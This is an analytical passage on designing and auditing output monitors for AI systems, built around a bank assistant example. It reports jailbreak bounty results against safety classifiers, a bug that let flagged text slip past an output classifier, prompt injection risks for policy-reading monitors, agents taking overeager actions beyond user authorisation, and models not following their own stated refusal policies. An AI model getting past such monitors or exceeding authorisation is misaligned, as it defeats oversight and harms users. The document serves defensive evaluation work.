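A classifier is most vulnerable near its learned boundary, where a small change can move an input across the threshold. The bank's labelled replies cover a tiny part of what people can write, and the score for everything else depends on how the model generalises. More training data can improve the boundary, but Ball and colleagues' theorem rules out an efficient filter that works for every model.

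Policy-reading models share this weakness, and they can also be swayed by instructions in the text they review. They receive the attacker's text in the same prompt as their own instructions, and Díaz and colleagues point out that current language models don't rigorously separate the two. A pattern matcher doesn't have the second problem because it never treats a reply as an instruction.

### What an average error rate leaves out

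An average error rate says little about any of these weaknesses, because attacks may be a tiny share of the traffic. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the cost. Let α be the probability that a given use of the system comes from an attacker. Let σ be the probability that this attacker gets a forbidden output past the monitor, and λ the least that such an output costs. If no use has a negative loss, then:

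```
expected loss per use ≥ α · σ · λ
```

The right-hand side counts only successful attacks. Other losses can only add to that amount, so the bound holds whatever the average error. It also holds for rules that an algorithm can decide, if the monitor doesn't enforce them perfectly.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the bank's sessions comes from a fraudster, and a successful fraud costs at least £5,000. The bank has 10,000 sessions a day and two monitors to choose from:

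| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary sessions | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a fraudster succeeds (σ) | 1% | 50% |
| Minimum expected fraud loss per day | £50 | £2,500 |

Monitor B makes a tenth as many mistakes with ordinary customers as Monitor A, but fraud costs the bank 50 times as much with Monitor B. Monitor A's mistakes annoy 100 customers a day, so the bank would still have to add the cost of the extra mistakes before choosing.

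A learned monitor that recognises more attacks lowers σ. A hard limit of £200 per customer per day on the assistant's transfers may leave σ unchanged, but it caps how much a fraudster can take. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* reports that two Google employees made a similar case in August 2026. They would let the model do the reasoning and have the surrounding infrastructure enforce strict limits on agents.

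All three quantities change. If somebody publishes a way past the monitor, more people will try it and more of them will succeed. If one group of attackers fails, the bank still can't conclude that σ is zero for everyone.

### Thousands of hours of attacks on classifiers

The red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers provides unusually detailed evidence of how often attackers succeed. In the 2025 programme, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They told participants how the system was designed and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

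About 183 people actively participated. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and reported it as over 3,000 hours. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The researchers then built a version that raised the model's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The people in the programme had attacked only the strict prototype, so their 3,000 hours of attempts are little evidence of how well the usable version resists human attackers.

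One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text. The same bug could let flagged text through even if the policy were a perfect formula, so the bank should have people attack the whole system as well as the policy.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four more practical systems. They counted a failure as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table gives computing costs relative to the first system:

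| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Judging outputs together with their prompts roughly halved the rate of serious failures. The production system, which adds a linear probe to the cascade, had one serious failure in over 1,700 hours of attacks. It used about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier.

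These counts are so small that if the first two systems were equally easy to beat, the exchange classifier would still do at least this much better by chance about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the last three systems together, which all judge the prompt and output as a pair. They had eight serious failures in 993,000 attempts, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But the systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the rewards and questions during the study, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference.

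### What "universal" excludes

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful attacker, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

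The term therefore excludes an attack that gets one or even several forbidden answers. In the 2025 programme, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the detail. Four reports contained an answer to the most resistant question, and over 30 contained an answer to the easiest. The researchers believe many of these answers were scored as more useful than they were, because the most successful attackers mainly exploited the scoring. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected at the time that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

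This distinction mattered in June 2026, when a jailbreak prompted the US government to order a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic classified the jailbreak as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", so the company could still maintain that nobody had found a universal one.

Attackers found universal jailbreaks for some of the systems in the table. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the production system during its test.

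Even if no universal jailbreak exists, a bank needs to know how often a single attempt succeeds, because one payment breaks R2 and one recommendation breaks R3. The nearest figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who replayed a sample of the prompts from their programme. About 14% succeeded against a model with only its own safety training, compared with 0.5% when the prototype's classifiers were added. At 0.5% per attempt, someone with three independent attempts would have about a 1.5% chance of at least one success, and someone with 200 would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

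### Keeping hostile text away from the judge

Designers can limit how much of an attacker's text a policy-reading monitor receives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that judges a coding agent's actions against a written policy. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not files, web pages or other tool results, where outsiders can plant instructions. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

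Including this material made the monitor worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised. But without it, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

The bank could do the same for payments, where the main danger may be an instruction planted in an invoice. It would help much less with R3, because the customer may be the attacker and the monitor needs the customer's messages.

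Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. That is a good reason to enforce R2 with a formula and a record of approvals instead.

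These error rates don't measure how the monitor would perform against someone who learns from each refusal. Claude Code limits attempts by stopping the agent and turning to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The bank could set a similar limit for each customer.

Even with these error rates, the monitor may be better than asking users to approve every command. Users had approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading carefully. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the monitor has since replaced approval of every command as the default.

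### One policy and attackers who adapt

None of these results compares the policy languages with one another. The red-teamers attacked only classifiers, and Anthropic tested its policy-reading monitor on a different task. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to write one policy in all five languages and have skilled people attack each version, adapting their methods to how it responds. A fixed collection of old attacks wouldn't be enough, because it would favour whichever language those attacks hadn't targeted.

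R2 would be a good policy to start with, since every language can enforce it with some help from other software. Each monitor should have the same record of approvals and the same false positive rate on ordinary payments. The researchers should assign attackers to the versions at random, give them equal time and pay, and show them the written policy or, for the classifier, the labelled examples.

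If the researchers measured failures per thousand attempts, they would need over two million attempts on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Anthropic's separate classifiers and its exchange classifier. They could learn more from each attacker by recording the time to the first forbidden payment. They should then let the defenders repair the policy and have the attackers try again, since a gap that takes five minutes to close for good is much less serious than one that keeps reopening.

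The researchers could also test predictability directly. Before the attacks begin, each team would write down how it expects its monitor to fail. Supporters of fixed rules should be able to list nearly all the successful attacks. If most of those attacks surprise them too, a bank has little reason to prefer fixed rules for their predictability.

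## Who can read, check and contest the policy

The bank's compliance officers have to approve the monitor's policy, a regulator may want to inspect it, and a customer may want to challenge a refused payment. Like fraudsters, these people want to know how the monitor will behave. The remaining disagreement is whether they need a rule they can read, or only good measurements of what the monitor does.

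Supporters of readable rules point out that tests cover only the cases somebody tried, and that a customer can't do much with a false positive rate. Alamdari and colleagues cite research on auditing that calls for explicit criteria an auditor can verify, instead of vague judgements about whether a system is "fair" or "safe". Supporters of measurement reply that the monitor may enforce something other than the text people read, and that a clear policy in English doesn't help a customer much if the monitor misapplies it to one reply in ten.

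### Four abilities

An overseer may need to read the rule, predict the verdict on a new output, explain a past verdict, or prove that a change to the policy did only what its authors meant. The policy languages differ on each:

| Language | Reading the rule | Predicting a verdict | Explaining a past verdict | Checking a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Easy for a short list, hard for thousands of terms | Certain | The matching text | Proof |
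| Grammars | Needs training | Certain | The tokens removed, if the bank logs them | Proof for regular grammars, but not for every context-free one |
| Formal specifications | Needs training | Certain if the labels are known | The events that led to the violation | Proof in the simpler logics |
| Trained classifiers | Easy for a constitution, impossible for the weights | Approximate | A score | Tests on samples |
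| Plain prose | Easy | Approximate | Written reasons, which may be wrong | Tests on samples |

A long word list is readable only in a limited sense. At five seconds per entry, an officer would need about 14 hours to read 10,000 terms and would still not know which phrases were missing.

A temporal formula is short, but few compliance officers have studied temporal logic. They will probably approve an English version while the monitor runs the formula, so somebody has to check that the two match.

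A constitution is much easier to read, but the classifier trained on it may enforce different rules. An early version of HaloGuard flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather, which nobody could have predicted from reading its categories.

The bank can measure how well people predict the monitor's verdicts by having an officer read the policy, write down the verdicts they expect on 100 new replies, and then run the monitor on those replies. The officer should get nearly all of them right if the policy is a short word list, but will get some wrong if it is prose, because the officer and the model will read the same sentence differently.

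### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The matching text explains a pattern's verdict, and a list of events explains a temporal monitor's. Anyone who has the rule can check either explanation by repeating the calculation. A classifier's score of 0.93 doesn't identify which part of the policy a reply broke. If the classifier scores every token, the bank can find where the score rose, but not why.

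A policy-reading model writes out its reasons, which seem much more useful than a verdict alone, but they can be wrong. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. OpenAI did not directly reward or penalize the reasoning in training, because it wants developers to be able to learn from it how the model reaches its verdicts. Rewarding plausible reasons might have made the reasoning more convincing without making it more accurate.

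The easiest error to catch is a reason that cites a rule the policy doesn't contain. The bank can require the monitor to quote the clause it relied on, and ordinary code can check that the quotation appears in the policy.

A reason that cites a real clause but had little to do with the verdict is harder to catch. Suppose the monitor blocks "many people move out of them as they approach retirement", and the stated reason is that the reply takes the customer's circumstances into account. The bank can delete "as they approach retirement" and run the monitor again. If the monitor still blocks the reply, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it passes the reply, the reason looks more credible, although the deletion may have changed the verdict in some other way.

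### Proving that an edit did only what was intended

Let *D* be the set of outputs on which the old and new policies give different verdicts, and *M* the set whose verdicts the bank meant to change. The edit had no side effects if:

```
D ⊆ M
```

For regular expressions, software can check this completely by running the automata for both versions side by side. If the bank adds an exception for "Bond Street" to its ban on "bond", the software can prove that every text with a new verdict contains "Bond Street". If the exception is too broad, the software returns a text that shows the problem. Software can also run this check on formulas in linear temporal logic, and AWS's analysis of Cedar policies has the same aim. A person still has to define *M* correctly.

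After retraining a classifier or editing a prose policy, the bank can only rerun old replies and look for unexpected changes. If it finds none in *n* randomly chosen replies, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of unexpected changes, *p*, is below the value that solves:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   which gives   p ≈ 3/n
```

With 10,000 replies, the limit is about 0.03%. At the bank's volume, that still allows up to three unexpected changes a day. The limit also assumes that future replies will resemble the old ones.

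### Whether models follow the policies they describe

A bank that never wrote a policy for its model might be tempted to ask the model what its policy is. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested how far such descriptions match behaviour. Mittal asked four models five questions about each of 45 categories of potentially harmful request, including when they would refuse and whether a fictional or professional framing would make a difference. A judge model then sorted each described policy into one of four types:

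- absolute, if the model would always refuse
- conditional, if it would comply under stated conditions
- adaptive, if the framing mattered as well
- opaque, if the answer was too vague to test.

In new conversations, Mittal sent the models harmful prompts, reworded versions of them, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This produced 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of testable cases in which a model did what its stated rule predicted, averaged over the categories.

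| Model | Absolute policies | Opaque policies | Harmful prompts refused | Reworded versions refused | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 94% | 75% | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 67% | 23% | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 66% | 14% | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 56% | 19% | 0.245 |

DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Consistency was also close to zero for "risky financial advice", the category nearest to R3, the ban on personalised investment advice. All four models' stated policies were of the same type in only five of the 45 categories.

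The scores are harder to interpret than the examples. On the harmful prompts, absolute, conditional and adaptive policies all predict a refusal, so a model that refuses more often scores higher whatever policy it stated. The ranking by consistency is the same as the ranking by refusals. The fall in refusals on reworded prompts may also be partly a measurement error. Some of those prompts were in Chinese, and software counted a substantial response as compliance if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases. If the phrases were all in English, a long refusal in Chinese would have counted as compliance.

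The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was also one of the models tested, although the paper calls it external. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86.7% of its classifications. Most disagreements concerned o4-mini: GPT-4o classified 13 more of that model's policies as too vague to test than DeepSeek-V3.1 did.

These weaknesses don't account for the post about Hinduism. A bank shouldn't file a model's description of itself as documentation of what the model does. But Mittal tested chatbots that had received no written policy, so the results don't measure how closely a monitor follows a policy in its prompt.

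### What Chinese standards require

Chinese standards rely mainly on measurement. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, applies to services that generate content for the public. It requires a "comprehensive" keyword library covering 17 risks, from inciting separatism to age discrimination, and classification models covering 31. It only recommends the best-known details, a minimum of 10,000 keywords and weekly updates, and a provider can pass the overall assessment without following them.

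The successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended national standard, though its introduction lists the filing and registration of AI services among its uses. It moves the specifications for the keyword library and classification models to an appendix "for reference", but the main text still requires providers to check users' inputs with keywords, classification models and other means. For models that run on a user's own device, it also requires a review of outputs with technology such as keyword libraries.

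The main text also requires at least 90% of a model's responses to contain none of the 31 risks. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions and check the answers by hand, then run a similar test using tools such as keywords and classifiers. The standard defines these responses as the model's output before any other processing, so the result doesn't measure an output monitor. A harmful answer that avoids the listed words will also pass a keyword check.

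Users learn fairly little about the rules. Providers must disclose a service's limitations and summarise its models and algorithms, but the transparency clause doesn't mention the keyword library. Providers must also accept complaints and set a time limit for handling them, but the complaints clause doesn't require reasons for a particular refusal. The newer standard does require providers to announce how many illegal or "unhealthy" inputs will lead to a suspension.

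### What the EU requires, and for whom

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people more information about individual decisions, but mostly about content they supplied themselves. The text from the Council of the EU, as adopted in 2022, sets different duties for different services:

| Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Providers of intermediary services | Explain in their terms how they restrict users' content, including any use of algorithms and human review |
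| The same providers, except most micro and small firms | Report at least once a year on automated moderation, including its purposes, accuracy and possible error rate |
| Hosting providers | Give affected users the reasons for a restriction, including the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to appeal |
| Online platforms, except most micro and small firms | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automation alone |

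The duty to give reasons applies when a provider restricts something because information "provided by the recipient of the service" is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. An assistant's draft reply is not information the customer provided, so the duty doesn't appear to cover a reply that a monitor blocks under R3. The same article mentions restrictions on payments, but only those a provider imposes because of a user's content, so it wouldn't cover a transfer refused under R2, the ban on paying unapproved payees.

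ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, which are among the Act's strictest. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the obligations cover ChatGPT's search function and include risk assessments and independent audits. It remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but they see a case for including it in the risk assessment as a "related system".

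The designation also lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. They could use the data to measure some of ChatGPT's behaviour themselves, even if nobody outside OpenAI could read the rules behind it.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing a policy helps customers contest it, but it may also help attackers evade it, especially if the bank publishes a word list or a classifier's weights. The formula for R2 is much safer to publish, because a fraudster would learn from it only that a payee needs approval, which is easy to guess. An attacker who reads a classifier's constitution learns which topics are forbidden, but not which wordings the classifier misses.

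Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Researchers found the faults in C4's word list because they could examine the list and the pages it removed. If the bank keeps its list secret, only its own staff can check it for faults.

The Digital Services Act lets very large services remove information from the public versions of their risk and audit reports if publishing it could create significant security vulnerabilities, among other grounds. They must still send the complete reports to the regulators and explain what they removed and why.

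The bank could similarly publish its rules, exceptions and error rates, and show the word lists and thresholds only to its regulator. A customer could still get a specific reason, such as "the reply would have recommended a particular fund", without learning the threshold. To make later changes detectable, the bank could publish a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file) for each version of a secret list. A regulator who received the list could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had altered the list, but could not confirm that the monitor had used it.

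### Writing the tolerated errors into the policy

Amer and colleagues propose a policy that people can read and that also tells them what to measure. If no monitor can enforce a policy exactly, they argue, the policy should specify which errors it tolerates, how often, under what conditions of use and against what adversary, and who reviews the cases it gets wrong. They acknowledge that this is a recommendation about good practice and doesn't follow from their theorems. For R3, such a statement might look like this:

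```
Errors tolerated:   misses at most 5% of forbidden replies
                    blocks at most 1% of permitted replies, and
                    at most 5% of permitted replies on investments
Conditions of use:  chats in English with personal customers
Adversary:          a customer who makes up to 20 attempts a day
                    and doesn't have the monitor's weights
Reviewers:          two compliance officers, who can change the
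                    policy or switch off the assistant
```

Amer and colleagues also want companies to distinguish proved guarantees from measured reliability and untested expectations. The bank could list R2 as proved, provided its records are right and every payment goes through the monitor. It could list R3's error rates as measured once it had run the tests. It would have to list its belief that R3 will withstand next year's attacks as an untested expectation.

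To check the first line of the statement, the officers would do better to run the monitor on several hundred replies already known to break R3 than to read a random sample of the replies it passed, though real violations may be harder to catch than the collected ones. In the earlier example of a day's traffic, the monitor passed 9,811 replies, of which 10 were forbidden. If the officers read 200 of the passed replies at random, they would have only about an 18% chance of finding even one miss, so they would learn very little from finding none.

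### An experiment with planted faults

Researchers could test whether overseers need a readable rule by hiding faults in a monitor and asking compliance officers to find them. The faults might include an overly broad exception or a phrase that the monitor always misses. Some officers would receive only the policy, others only test results and the means to run the monitor, and the rest would receive both. The researchers would repeat the test for each policy language, give every group the same time, and count false alarms as well as faults found.

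If officers without the rule found as many faults as those who had it, a regulator would have less reason to insist on rules that people can read. That result might not apply to customers, who, unlike officers, can't run the monitor as often as they like. A separate trial could give some customers a general refusal and others a specific reason, then compare how many wrongful blocks each group got reversed. Independent reviewers would have to decide which blocks were wrongful, including those that no customer challenged.
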